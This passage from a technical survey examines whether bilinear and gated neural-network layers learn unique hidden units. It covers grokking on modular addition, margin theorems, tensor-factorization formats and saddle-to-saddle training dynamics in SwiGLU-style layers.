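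Gromov trained such a network on part of the table of sums, using squared error, ordinary gradient descent and no regularization. The network first memorized the training pairs and much later began to answer new pairs correctly, a delay known as grokking. By then, its weights were periodic and nearly satisfied the phase condition. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, produced similar units that satisfied the condition more closely. Weight decay therefore isn't necessary for single-frequency units here, although regularization usually helped the network generalize sooner and from less data.

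When the layer was wide enough, several units shared each frequency, with roughly random phases. These are not spare copies, since a single squared unit can't cancel its own unwanted terms. According to Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, six squared units can fit one frequency exactly. This agrees with the three multiplicative units that a real frequency block needs, since two squares make one product:

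$$f(a)g(b)=\tfrac14\big(f(a)+g(b)\big)^2-\tfrac14\big(f(a)-g(b)\big)^2$$

### The largest margin and its many solutions

Morwani and colleagues prove that networks of this form need single-frequency units to reach the largest margin. Their theorem requires a prime $p>2$, at least $4(p-1)$ units and the full table of sums. Every active unit in a network with the largest margin then satisfies Gromov's phase condition, and the network uses every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$.

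The theorem rules out other solutions that answer every question correctly. One is a lookup table, which uses two units for each pair $(a,b)$, or $2p^2$ in total. For $p=71$, its normalized margin is about one sixth of the maximum, which shows how a margin can determine the form of the units when accuracy alone can't.

However, the theorem limits the sum of the units' cubed lengths instead of using ordinary weight decay. A unit's length here includes all its input and output weights. Bazerque and colleagues pointed out that cubing the lengths of component vectors replaces $\sum s^{2/3}$ with $\sum s$. One unit then has the same penalty as several smaller copies that add up to it. Morwani and colleagues chose the cubed norm because this property lets them combine optimal units freely, as their proof requires.

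They trained networks with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 71 for 40,000 steps. With squared units and the cubed norm, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost all of each unit's input weight was at one frequency. With ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, typically around 90% of a unit's input weight was at one frequency. In both networks, the units were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

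But even a solution with the largest margin doesn't have unique units. The rotations that leave a real frequency block unchanged also apply here, as shifts of the three phases. They don't change the function or any of the lengths, so neither weight decay nor margin maximization selects one of the resulting sets of units over another.

### What decides the frequencies and their order

The input encoding can determine which frequencies a network learns first. Kunin and colleagues encode the integer $a$ by cyclically shifting the entries of a fixed vector by $a$ places. One-hot encoding is a special case. They analyse squared units with small initial weights and squared error, using an approximation in which training alternates between two stages. In the first stage, inactive units turn towards the directions that best match the remaining error. Once some of them become large, the active units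 adjust together until the loss stops falling.

At the start, the best direction for an inactive unit has the frequency with the largest coefficient in the encoding. After a group of units has fitted that frequency, the same calculation applies to the remaining ones. The network therefore learns frequencies in decreasing order of their coefficients. The waiting time before each new frequency has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube of that frequency's coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the bound eight times larger.

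Kunin and colleagues tested this with $p=20$, 18 units and an encoding of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. Gradient descent learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and the units formed one group per frequency, with different phases in each group. The theory assumes that the units of a group become active together, and their proof that the approximation converges to gradient flow covers only a simpler kind of network. The close match in this experiment is good evidence that the approximation also works for this one.

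With one-hot inputs, all nonzero frequencies have equal coefficients, so the encoding gives no order. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the random start then decides. A squared unit with random weights contains every frequency. While the weights are small, each frequency in each unit grows independently of all the others. For one frequency in one unit, let $A$ be the amplitude of the input weights, $B$ that of the output weights, and $D$ the error in the phase condition. Then, approximately,

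$$\frac{dA}{dt}=2pAB\cos D,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=pA^2\cos D$$

A frequency's amplitude grows faster when it is larger or when the phase error is smaller, and $D$ itself shrinks towards zero. If all the amplitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest initial phase error comes to dominate the unit.

This explains why unit 7, say, may have frequency 3 in one run and frequency 9 in another. Renumbering the units wouldn't matter by itself, but the phases also come from the random start. In an experiment with $p=23$ and 512 ReLU units, He and colleagues found all 11 frequencies, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost uniformly around the circle. Another seed would produce another sample of phases, so the units from the two runs would not match exactly, although very wide layers could contain many close pairs.

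He and colleagues also trained on 75% of the table with strong weight decay. During memorization, each unit contained a mixture of frequencies, one of which was strongest. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the strongest continued to grow, and the test loss fell sharply. So in this case weight decay brings each unit closer to a single frequency, but the initial weights largely determine which frequency that is.

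If a network uses only some of the frequencies, the task doesn't favour one set over another of the same form. For a prime $p$, we can relabel every integer $n$ as $rn$ modulo $p$, for any nonzero $r$. This changes the frequencies, but the sums are still correct and the weights keep the same lengths.

### The same family but different members

Addition modulo $p$ is an example of combining two elements of a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied other groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*, including $S_5$, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. In these groups, irreducible representations replace frequencies as the possible building blocks for a solution. They are basic ways of writing the group's elements as matrices so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices.

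Chughtai and colleagues trained small ReLU networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. All the networks used the same general method. They converted the inputs to representation matrices, used the hidden layer to compute the matrix product, and compared it with the possible answers. In the $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed most closely, 119 hidden units belonged to a four-dimensional representation called the standard representation and 7 to the one-dimensional sign representation. The other two units were always off.

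Across 50 seeds on $S_5$, however, the networks varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Most often they learned two, usually the sign and standard representations. Some networks learned others, including five-dimensional ones, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, meaning that the same principles apply to every network, but against strong universality, which would require every network to learn the same features and circuits.

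The choice of representation wasn't completely random, since the sign representation consistently appeared early and lower-dimensional representations were generally more common. But weight norm alone doesn't explain the choice. The networks learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, which is also four-dimensional and performs better for the same total weight norm. A procedure that always found the solution with the smallest norm should not produce this result.

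For $S_5$, the theorem of Morwani and colleagues predicts that every nontrivial representation appears, and this held in their network of 2,000 squared units, trained with the cubed norm. The penalty could explain part of the difference from Chughtai and colleagues' results, since ordinary weight decay favours few large components and the cubed norm doesn't. But Chughtai and colleagues also used narrower layers, ReLU units and only part of the data for training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

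## How do depth and other factorization formats change the bias?

The tendency towards few components depends on writing the tensor as a sum of products of three vectors. Other formats build the tensor from different products, and training lowers a different kind of rank. Some of these ranks determine only which subspaces the factors span, so the individual directions remain undetermined however low the rank gets.

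### Extra matrices on each component

Hariz, Kadri and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization with Polynomial Growth in Deep Tensor Factorization*, keep the CP format but put extra matrices in front of each vector. With one extra matrix per vector, a three-way tensor becomes

$$T=\sum_h (A_hp_h)\otimes(B_hw_h)\otimes(C_hv_h)$$

Each component has its own matrices, and training adjusts them along with the vectors. This format can't express any tensor that ordinary CP can't, but gradient flow moves through it differently. Let $s$ be the product of the lengths of $p$, $w$ and $v$, and let $m$ be the number of extra matrices per vector. If all the vectors and matrices in a component start with equal norms, then

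$$\frac{ds}{dt}=3\delta\,s^{4/3+m}$$

where $\delta$ plays the role that $\gamma$ has in the ordinary growth law. The exponent rises without limit as $m$ grows, which is the polynomial growth in the paper's title.

However, $s$ leaves out the matrices. The full component has a size of at most $s^{1+m}$, and exactly that if the matrices have rank one and line up perfectly with each other and the vectors. In that case, the exponent for the full component is $2-\tfrac{2}{3(m+1)}$, which never reaches 2. This is the ordinary law for a component with $3(m+1)$ vectors. Even so, depth greatly widens the gap between competing components. Take two such components with constant growth coefficients of 1 and 0.8, and start every factor at length 0.1:

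| Extra matrices per vector | Exponent for $s$ | Exponent for the full component | Time until the first reaches size 1 | Size of the second at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 9 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2,500 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.78 | 1.4 million | 0.000000008 |

Hariz and colleagues tested the effect in more than 1,500 runs, with zero to five extra matrices per vector and many initial scales and seeds. The target was a $10\times10\times10\times10$ tensor of rank five with 20% of its entries observed. Without extra matrices, the number of active components varied widely and was usually well above five. With more matrices, it varied much less and was close to five.

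Extra depth can also push the rank too low. With 85% of the entries missing, the best run at depth five kept only three components and had a test loss of 0.82, while the best run without extra matrices had a loss of about 0.00003. An accurate fit can also have many components. With 75% missing, the best run at depth one had a test loss of about 0.000015 but 67 active components, so we can't infer anything about those components from the uniqueness of the five-component decomposition.

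Deep CP doesn't change the conditions under which the units are unique. The tensor is still a sum of rank-one components, so Kruskal's condition applies to the vectors $A_hp_h$, $B_hw_h$ and $C_hv_h$. But units in real networks don't each have their own matrices. A linear layer in front of a bilinear layer is one matrix that all the units share, which couples their growth in a way that this theorem doesn't cover.

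### Tucker factorization

A Tucker factorization combines three factor matrices with a smaller or equally large three-way array, the core $K$:

$$T_{kij}=\sum_{a,b,c}K_{abc}\,A_{ka}B_{ib}C_{jc}$$

A layer in Tucker format would multiply every value feature by every gate feature and weight the products by the core tensor $K$. CP is the special case in which $K_{abc}$ is zero unless $a=b=c$.

This format's notion of rank is the multilinear rank, which consists of three numbers. Each is the rank of the matrix formed by using one index of $T$ for the rows and merging the other two for the columns. The three numbers are the dimensions of the subspaces that the output, value and gate vectors need to span.

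A low multilinear rank fixes those subspaces but not the directions within them. For any rotation $R$, we can replace $B$ with $BR$ and rotate the core to compensate without changing $T$. CP requires a diagonal core, and the same rotation would usually add nonzero entries off the diagonal, so CP components can be unique.

Hariz, Kadri and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Tucker Factorization*, argue that training favors a sparse core, and sparsity usually depends on the choice of coordinates. A slice of the core contains all the entries $K_{abc}$ that share one index, such as $b$. The difference between the squared length of that slice and that of the matching column of $B$ stays constant during gradient flow. The column and slice therefore behave like the two factors in a matrix factorization, where the percentage growth rate doesn't depend on size.

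With extra matrices, so that each column of $B$ is a product of $m$ matrices and a vector, a slice's growth rate can scale with its size to the power $m+1$, under a condition on the size of the other factors. Large slices then grow faster than small ones, which stay near zero. Hariz and colleagues call the result structured sparsity, because the entries of a slice vanish together, and they prove that a core with few large slices is close to a tensor of low multilinear rank.

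Structured sparsity can select a subspace, but not particular axes within it. Suppose three of ten slices are nonzero. Rotating the three corresponding columns among themselves, with the matching rotation of the core, leaves the other seven slices at zero, so every set of axes in the three-dimensional subspace gives the same number of zero slices. The extra matrices do break the rotation symmetry of gradient flow, since each column has its own. The dynamics might therefore still favor some axes, but the theorem doesn't identify any.

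Their experiments count slices and columns, which doesn't settle this either. The target was a $10\times10\times10$ tensor with multilinear rank $(3,3,3)$ and 70% of its entries observed. Deeper models ended with fewer active columns and a low test error. All the models were trained with Adam, which is not symmetric under rotations even when the model has no extra matrices, so the optimizer may have contributed to the sparsity.

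After training, one can choose axes with the higher-order singular value decomposition, which rotates the core until its slices are orthogonal and sorts the slices by size. If the sizes all differ, the axes are unique up to sign. But this method computes the axes from $T$, so it returns the same ones regardless of which columns training produced.

### Tubal factorization

The tubal format treats a three-way array as a matrix whose entries are vectors, called tubes. Two such arrays are multiplied like matrices, except that the product of two entries is their circular convolution. A Fourier transform along the tubes turns this into ordinary matrix multiplication, done separately at each frequency. The tubal rank is the number of nonzero singular tubes in this format's version of the singular value decomposition.

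*Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* studies the recovery of a target of low tubal rank from linear measurements, using the factorization $U*U^\top$, where $*$ is the tubal product. It proves that gradient descent gets close to the target with high probability, given enough well-behaved measurements, a sufficiently small Gaussian initialization and at least three times as many columns in $U$ as the target's tubal rank. A smaller initial scale $\alpha$ allows a smaller error, and the number of steps grows only logarithmically in $1/\alpha$.

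We can see both the early training and the remaining freedom from the update rule, which has the form

$$U_{t+1}=(I+\mu E_t)*U_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the step size, and $E_t$ depends on the measurements and on $U_t*U_t^\top$. While $U_t$ is small, $E_t$ hardly changes, so training multiplies $U$ by nearly the same array at every step. This is a power method, and it turns the span of the columns towards the strongest directions in $E_0$. In an experiment with a $10\times10\times4$ target of tubal rank three, this stage took about 3,000 steps, and the test error stayed large throughout. The error then fell as the columns grew.

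In the tubal format, the power method multiplies by a fixed array at every step, as it does for matrices, whereas for CP tensors it raises the ratios between competing directions to a power. The random start therefore has little influence on the final subspace. But as in matrix factorization, the update only multiplies $U$ from the left, so the columns keep the rotation they started with, and a Gaussian start favors no particular rotation. The tubal format therefore has no canonical columns, although its theorem about low rank is stronger than the one for CP.

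### Hierarchical factorization

A hierarchical factorization applies the CP format repeatedly along a tree, which makes it the closest of these formats to a stack of multiplicative layers. For a tensor with four indices, one can pair the first two and the last two:

$$T_{ijkl}=\sum_r c_r\,X^{(r)}_{ij}\,Y^{(r)}_{kl},\qquad X^{(r)}_{ij}=\sum_q a_{rq}\,w_{qi}\,v_{qj}$$

The matrices $Y^{(r)}$ have the same form as $X^{(r)}$ but have their own weights. In *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Razin, Maman and Cohen (2022) call each product in one of these sums a local component. In the sum for $X^{(r)}$, local component $q$ consists of the rows $w_q$ and $v_q$ and the weights $a_{rq}$ for all $r$. These are the value row, gate row and output column of a bilinear unit.

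The hierarchical tensor rank is a list of matrix ranks, one for each node of the tree except the root. For the node that joins the first two indices, the matrix rank is that of $T$ reshaped to have rows indexed by $(i,j)$ and columns by $(k,l)$. This rank is at most the number of terms in the sum over $r$.

A tensor can have a low hierarchical rank but a very high tensor rank. Let each index of $T_{ijkl}$ take ten values, and let $T_{ijkl}$ be 1 when $i=j$ and $k=l$, and 0 otherwise. The hierarchical format needs ten local components for each of the pairs $(i,j)$ and $(k,l)$ and one at the root, 21 in total, while CP needs 100 components.

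Razin and colleagues prove that, in a binary tree with a balanced start, local components follow the same growth law as the components of a three-way CP factorization, except that $\gamma$ also depends on the weights in the rest of the tree. Those weights determine how a local component affects $T$. If one local component starts larger than another at the same node and always has at least as large a $\gamma$, the smaller one can't exceed $(\sigma^{-1/3}+c/\alpha)^{-3}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the larger one, $\alpha$ is the initial scale and $c$ is a positive constant. This bound goes to zero with $\alpha$.

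The missing step is to show that the larger component's $\gamma$ stays at least as large throughout training. Without it, there is no proof that training minimizes the hierarchical rank, and the evidence for low rank is experimental. When Razin and colleagues fitted a four-index target whose hierarchical ranks were all five, the local components grew one after another and the reconstruction error was only 0.005.

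More than one solution may have "as few local components as possible." Razin and colleagues construct completion problems with several minimal lists of ranks, where one solution has a lower rank at one node and another has a lower rank at a different node. Usevich and colleagues raise a similar possibility for stacks of squared units. A network with layer widths 2, 4, 4, 2 might reduce either to 2, 3, 4, 2 or to 2, 4, 3, 2, with the units unique in each case.

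When the number of local components is minimal at every node, the lower units can be unique even if the upper ones aren't. With one output, the sum over $r$ is a matrix factorization, so we can mix the $X^{(r)}$ with any invertible matrix and compensate in the $Y^{(r)}$. This changes the weights $a_{rq}$ but not the rows $w_q$ and $v_q$, so those rows are unique up to order and scale if the $X^{(r)}$, stacked into a three-way tensor, satisfy Kruskal's condition.

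### Two stacked bilinear layers

Let the first layer have units $(w_q,v_q,p_q)$ and the second have units $(\bar w_u,\bar v_u,\bar p_u)$. Without biases or skip connections, the stack computes

$$y=\sum_u\bar p_u\Big(\sum_q(\bar w_u\cdot p_q)(w_q\cdot x)(v_q\cdot x)\Big)\Big(\sum_q(\bar v_u\cdot p_q)(w_q\cdot x)(v_q\cdot x)\Big)$$

Every term is a product of four linear functions of $x$, so this is a polynomial of degree four.

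The first layer's output columns appear only in dot products with the second layer's rows. For any invertible matrix $G$, we can therefore replace each $p_q$ with $Gp_q$ and multiply each $\bar w_u$ and $\bar v_u$ by the inverse transpose of $G$. If the space between the layers has 256 dimensions, this gives 65,536 free parameters. Every hidden unit in both layers keeps the same activation on every input, but the output columns of two networks can look unrelated even if their units match.

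Gradient flow removes part of this freedom. The matrix

$$\sum_q p_qp_q^\top-\sum_u\big(\bar w_u\bar w_u^\top+\bar v_u\bar v_u^\top\big)$$

stays constant during training, so after a small start the two sums end up nearly equal. If they have full rank, only rotations preserve this equality. With a Gaussian start, all of those rotations are equally likely.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, simplify trained networks by changing the basis between layers. They unfold a stack of bilinear layers into a tree with the same weights on every branch and a copy of $x$ at every leaf. They then rotate the spaces between layers to align with the directions that matter most for the whole network. In a three-layer classifier of house-number digits, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The effective dimension,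 out of 256, was 3.3 between the first and second layers and 13.3 between the second and third.

These low numbers don't mean that only a few hidden units were active. The layers in this model have no output matrix $P$, so the space between layers is the space of hidden units, and the rotation mixes those units. The rotation also turns each layer into a full core tensor, as in Tucker, rather than another bilinear layer. Training used AdamW with strong weight decay, so the result isn't evidence of an implicit bias.

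Stacking also creates an ambiguity in the units themselves. Consider the function $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, which needs two units in the first layer and one in the second. The first layer can compute

- $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$,
- $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$, or
- $x_1x_4$ and $x_2x_3$.

No unit symmetry relates these solutions, and their weights can have the same lengths, so weight decay doesn't favor any of them. With independent Gaussian inputs and weights, permuting the inputs turns one solution into another without changing the training problem, so gradient descent is equally likely to reach each of the three. A hierarchical factorization avoids this ambiguity because its tree specifies which indices are combined first, but in a stack of layers all four factors take the same input $x$. The function determines only the symmetrized tensor, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove for polynomial networks of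 any depth. Here that tensor contains no information about the pairing.

This ambiguity arises only for special weights. If both factors in the second-layer unit take a mixture of the two first-layer units as input, and the four first-layer rows are independent, the pairing is usually unique. For stacks of squared units with at least two outputs and no layer wider than the one before, the finiteness result of Usevich and colleagues covers almost all weights. But sparse connections like those in the example are atypical, and a task may well favor them.

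The three-way growth law still holds for the units in both layers of the stack, as it does for any bilinear layer inside a larger network. However, the stack's output is a product of nine weights, three from a second-layer unit and three from each of the two first-layer units it multiplies. When the weights start near zero, halving them all therefore makes the initial wait about 128 times longer, compared with twice as long for a single layer.

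Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) give the strongest training guarantee for stacked quadratic layers in *Backward Feature Correction*. They prove that a variant of stochastic gradient descent can learn certain deep networks of squared units to any accuracy, in time polynomial in the input dimension. The target's layers must narrow quickly, and each deeper layer must contribute much less to the output than the one before. The network also needs skip connections. The guarantee concerns prediction error, so it doesn't imply that two runs learn the same units.

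Their analysis does show why the lower units may change late in training. Let $f=x_1^4+2x_2^4$, and suppose the target is

$$f+\tfrac{1}{10}\,(f+x_3^2)^2$$

If only the lower layers train, they may learn a version of $f$ with $x_1^2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2$ in place of $x_1^2$, which mixes $x_3$ into a feature that should depend on $x_1$ alone. Once a higher layer learns the last term, this mixture no longer reduces the error, and the lower layers can return to $f$. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar correction in AlexNet, an image classifier. They trained its first layer alone for 80 epochs, by which point its features had stopped improving. The features improved again when all the layers trained together.

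## Does the theory carry over to SwiGLU and other gated layers?

A SwiGLU or GEGLU unit with small weights behaves almost like a bilinear unit with half the output, so training from small initial weights should begin as it does in a bilinear layer, with some units growing faster than others. The two kinds of unit become less alike as the gates grow, and the closest theorems cover related networks, not SwiGLU itself. A layer with a plain sigmoid gate instead starts out more like a matrix factorization.

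### Small gates are almost linear

Near zero, the two common gate functions are

$$\text{swish}(z)\approx\frac z2+\frac{z^2}4,\qquad \text{GELU}(z)\approx\frac z2+\frac{z^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

A SwiGLU unit with small weights therefore adds approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p\,(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)+\tfrac14\,p\,(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)^2$$

to the output. The first term is half a bilinear unit, and the second is cubic in the input. Halving all the weights divides the first by 8 and the second by 16, so the bilinear term dominates when the weights are small. This is a Taylor expansion, not a published theorem about SwiGLU, and it holds only while $v\cdot x$ is small. At $v\cdot x=0.1$, the linear term gives a gate of 0.05 and the true value is 0.0525. At 1, the linear term gives 0.5 and the true value is 0.73, and at $-1$ they are $-0.5$ and $-0.27$.

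While the expansion holds, a unit whose three vectors all have length $\ell$ grows half as fast as it would in a bilinear layer, with $d\ell/dt=\gamma\ell^2/2$. Suppose two units point the same way and start with lengths 0.01 and 0.008. When the longer one reaches 0.1, the other has reached 0.029. A bilinear layer would produce the same gap in half the time.

The expansion applies to each unit separately, so a unit that is still near zero outputs approximately half of what a bilinear unit with the same weights would, even when other units have large gates. Its gradient depends on the error the other units have left.

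The bilinear term can also vanish on average. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the target is $x_1x_2x_3$, then the product of any two linear functions of $x$ is uncorrelated with the target, so $\gamma=0$. The cubic term then starts the growth, so a unit's percentage growth rate is proportional to $\ell^2$ instead of $\ell$, and halving the initial lengths quadruples the wait instead of doubling it.

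The original gated linear unit used a sigmoid gate, which is about $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$ near zero. The constant term contributes $\tfrac12p\,(w\cdot x)$, which doesn't involve the gate row $v$. Early training then acts on $p$ and $w$ as in a matrix factorization, where two units with the same direction keep the same ratio of lengths. In the example above, the shorter unit would have length 0.08 when the longer one reached 0.1. The bilinear term, $\tfrac14p\,(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$, dominates only if the error has no linear correlation with the input.

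ReGLU uses ReLU as its gate. Since $\text{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac z2+\tfrac{|z|}2$, each unit also has a bilinear term, but the term from $\tfrac{|z|}2$ doesn't become smaller relative to the bilinear one as the weights shrink.

### Which balance laws survive

In a bilinear layer, gradient flow keeps the differences between $\|p\|^2$, $\|w\|^2$ and $\|v\|^2$ constant. For a general gate $\sigma$, with $e$ again the error that remains, the same calculation gives

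$$\frac{d\|p\|^2}{dt}=\frac{d\|w\|^2}{dt}=2\,\mathbb E\big[(p\cdot e)(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(v\cdot x)\big]$$

so $\|w\|^2-\|p\|^2$ is constant for every gate. The gate row obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\|v\|^2-\|p\|^2\big)=2\,\mathbb E\big[(p\cdot e)(w\cdot x)\,\varphi(v\cdot x)\big],\qquad \varphi(z)=z\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$$

Rawal and DeWeese derive the same $\varphi$ for adjacent layers of ordinary deep networks and call it the homogeneity defect. It is zero when multiplying the input of $\sigma$ by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Applying the formula to gated units gives:

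| Gate | $\varphi(z)$ | Value–output difference | Gate–output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 0 | constant | constant |
| ReLU (ReGLU) | 0 | constant | constant |
| Swish (SwiGLU) | about $z^2/4$ near zero, never above 0.44 | constant | drifts slowly at first |
| GELU (GEGLU) | about $0.40z^2$ near zero, never above 0.30 | constant | drifts slowly at first |
| Sigmoid | about $-1/2$ near zero | constant | drifts from the start |

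For SwiGLU, we can estimate how far the drift goes. Let $\kappa=\mathbb E[(\hat p\cdot e)(\hat w\cdot x)(\hat v\cdot x)^2]$, and suppose that the unit starts balanced and that $\kappa/\gamma$ stays constant as it grows. To leading order,

$$\|v\|^2-\|p\|^2\approx\frac{\kappa}{3\gamma}\,\ell^3$$

If $\kappa=\gamma$, the imbalance is about 0.3% of $\ell^2$ when $\ell=0.01$ and 3% when $\ell=0.1$. A smaller initialization doesn't reduce the imbalance, because it builds up during growth. A fully grown SwiGLU unit should therefore have $w$ and $p$ of nearly equal length, but its gate row may be longer or shorter.

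### Growth after the gates open

A single size $s=\|p\|\|w\|\|v\|$ no longer determines how fast a unit grows, since making $v$ longer changes the shape of the gate. Let $a$ be the common length of $p$ and $w$, let $b$ be the length of $v$, and define

$$g(b)=\mathbb E\big[(\hat p\cdot e)(\hat w\cdot x)\,\sigma(b\,\hat v\cdot x)\big]$$

The lengths then obey

$$\frac{da}{dt}=a\,g(b),\qquad\frac{db}{dt}=a^2g'(b)$$

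For a small SwiGLU gate, $g(b)\approx\gamma b/2$, which is the half-speed bilinear law. For a large one, swish is close to ReLU, so $g(b)$ is roughly $b\,\Gamma$ with

$$\Gamma=\mathbb E\big[(\hat p\cdot e)(\hat w\cdot x)\,\text{ReLU}(\hat v\cdot x)\big]$$

ReGLU follows this law at every length. In both limits, longer gate rows make $p$ and $w$ grow by a larger percentage, so larger units keep their advantage. But the coefficient changes from $\gamma/2$ to $\Gamma$ as the gate rows get longer, and the unit with the largest $\gamma$ need not have the largest $\Gamma$. The order in which small units start to grow therefore doesn't determine which will be most useful once their gates are large.

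With a sigmoid gate, $g(b)$ doesn't vanish as $b$ goes to zero unless the linear correlation also vanishes. This removes the main reason small units stay small while a larger one grows.

### Racing units and racing directions

The contrast between SwiGLU and sigmoid gates matches a more general distinction in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026). A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would still lower the loss. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training slows near one saddle, the loss then falls quickly, and training slows again near another saddle, where the network uses a larger number of effective units.

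Zhang and colleagues study layers that sum the outputs of many units and distinguish two causes of this pattern. If each unit is linear in its incoming weights, every unit turns towards the direction that is strongest in the data. The weight matrices become low-rank, but many units share each direction. If each unit is quadratic in its incoming weights, a difference in the initial weights lets one unit outgrow the rest, and the network becomes sparse. They call the first outcome distributed features and the second localized features.

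The result for the quadratic case covers layers with one output and small Gaussian initial weights of scale $\varepsilon$. In an approximation to early training, when one unit reaches ordinary size, all the others are still of order $\varepsilon$. A bilinear layer with one output fits this form if we stack $w$ and $v$ into one vector, because $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$ is quadratic in that vector.

For other activations, Zhang and colleagues argue that the lowest-order term of the Taylor expansion determines whether the linear or quadratic case applies, as long as the data contains structure that term can fit. They simulate units of the form $(u\cdot x)\tanh(u\cdot x)$, whose expansion starts with a quadratic term, and see the predicted saddle-to-saddle dynamics. These are gated units with a tanh gate and equal value and gate rows. By the same rule, SwiGLU and GEGLU belong to the quadratic case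 and sigmoid gates to the linear case.

Two of their experiments show how random initialization affects training in the quadratic case. Adding units to a linear attention layer, which has the same quadratic structure, shortened the plateaus in the loss, while adding units to a linear network had little effect. With more units, the largest random starting values are closer together, so the largest exceeds the next by less. Making all the relevant singular values equal removed the later plateaus in the linear network but not in the attention layer, where differences between the units still made them grow at different times. So in the quadratic case, training can select a few units even if the data doesn't favor any direction, but which units it selects then depends on the random initialization.

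The argument is partly heuristic after the first unit has grown, and the analysis of training covers only two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the same distinction predicts what happens in each layer of a deep network. Applying the theory to a transformer would also require explaining which layer adds a unit next, which they leave open.

### Later saddles and deeper networks

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by $c$ scales the output by a fixed power of $c$. They consider saddle points where some units are active and the rest are zero, and prove that gradient flow started close enough to one stays near it for a long time. During that time, the weights of the near-zero units stay small but converge in direction.

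The small weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a constrained problem, which is to maximize the correlation between their output and the remaining error. This correlation plays the same role as $\gamma$ in the growth law, and again the initial direction determines which stationary point the weights approach. Different seeds can therefore produce different units, even when the weights converge in direction in every run.

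In Kumar and Haupt's experiments, gradient descent then left the saddle and approached another one with a similar pattern of inactive units. They don't prove that this happens, but they base a training algorithm on it. The algorithm adds one neuron at a time, with initial weights chosen to correlate with the error, and retrains the whole network after each addition.

Bilinear and ReGLU layers are homogeneous of degree three. SwiGLU layers are not homogeneous, but the leading term of each unit near zero is. This suggests that inactive SwiGLU units behave like bilinear and ReGLU units near a saddle, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

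Low-rank results for deeper networks need not involve individual units. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) prove that the deeper weight matrices are close to rank one along the direction in which the weights can leave the saddle at zero fastest. The guaranteed ratio of the first singular value to the second grows only like the fourth root of the layer number, so doubling it takes a layer sixteen times deeper. Early layers can have higher rank, and in one of their examples the first weight matrix has rank two.

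We would expect units that share a direction to produce rank one in this sense, as in Zhang and colleagues' linear case, so rank one doesn't imply that one unit has come to dominate the others.

A network need not learn the distinct features of a target in separate stages. Rawal and DeWeese consider deep networks with one output, smooth activations with a positive slope at zero, and a target that is a sum of nonlinear features. If the target is linearly correlated with the input, the network leaves the first saddle along a single direction that combines all the features in fixed proportions. The lowest-order term of a sigmoid-gated layer is also linear, so these layers may mix features in the same way at the start. SwiGLU layers have no linear term, because their lowest-order term is a product of two projections of the input.

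### Layers with fixed gates

Fixing the gates makes it possible to analyze a gated layer much later in training. If the gate values $g_h(x)$ are given in advance, the layer computes

$$y=\sum_h p_h\,(w_h\cdot x)\,g_h(x)$$

and only two trained vectors remain in each unit. Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, study classifiers of this kind. They assume that the training loss approaches zero and that the weights converge in direction. The limiting direction is then a stationary point of the same kind of minimum-norm problem as in Lyu and Li's theorem.

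For two layers and one output, this amounts to minimizing $\sum_h|p_h|\,\|w_h\|$. This penalty is a group lasso, which favors setting entire units to zero. But its exponent is 1, whereas the corresponding penalty for a bilinear layer, $\sum_h s_h^{2/3}$, has an exponent of $2/3$. With fixed gates, splitting one unit into two smaller copies with the same gate does not change the penalty.

Lippl and colleagues compared this limit with networks they trained for 3,200 steps to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A classifier that minimized the predicted norm directly was slightly more accurate than the gated network, but the two disagreed on more than 10% of the validation images. The limit therefore describes the networks' accuracy better than it describes the solutions they had reached.

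They also approximated ReLU networks by freezing their gates. The approximation predicted a trained network's outputs better with gates taken from that network than with random gates, though its predictions still differed substantially from the actual outputs. The choice of gates evidently matters, and a theory that takes the gates as given can't explain that choice.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyzes how fast deep linear networks learn when their gates are supplied with the data. The gates divide the network into pathways, each linear when open. From small initial weights, the pathways compete to fit the data, and a pathway used in more tasks learns faster because more examples contribute to its gradient.

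In the main test, a network has to connect any of several input domains to any of several output domains. It could learn a separate pathway for every connection or one shared representation for all of them. The network reliably learned the shared representation once training included about 40% of the possible connections, and it could then handle connections it had never seen. For a gated layer, this suggests that units whose gates are open on many useful examples should grow first, because $\gamma$ averages over the data.

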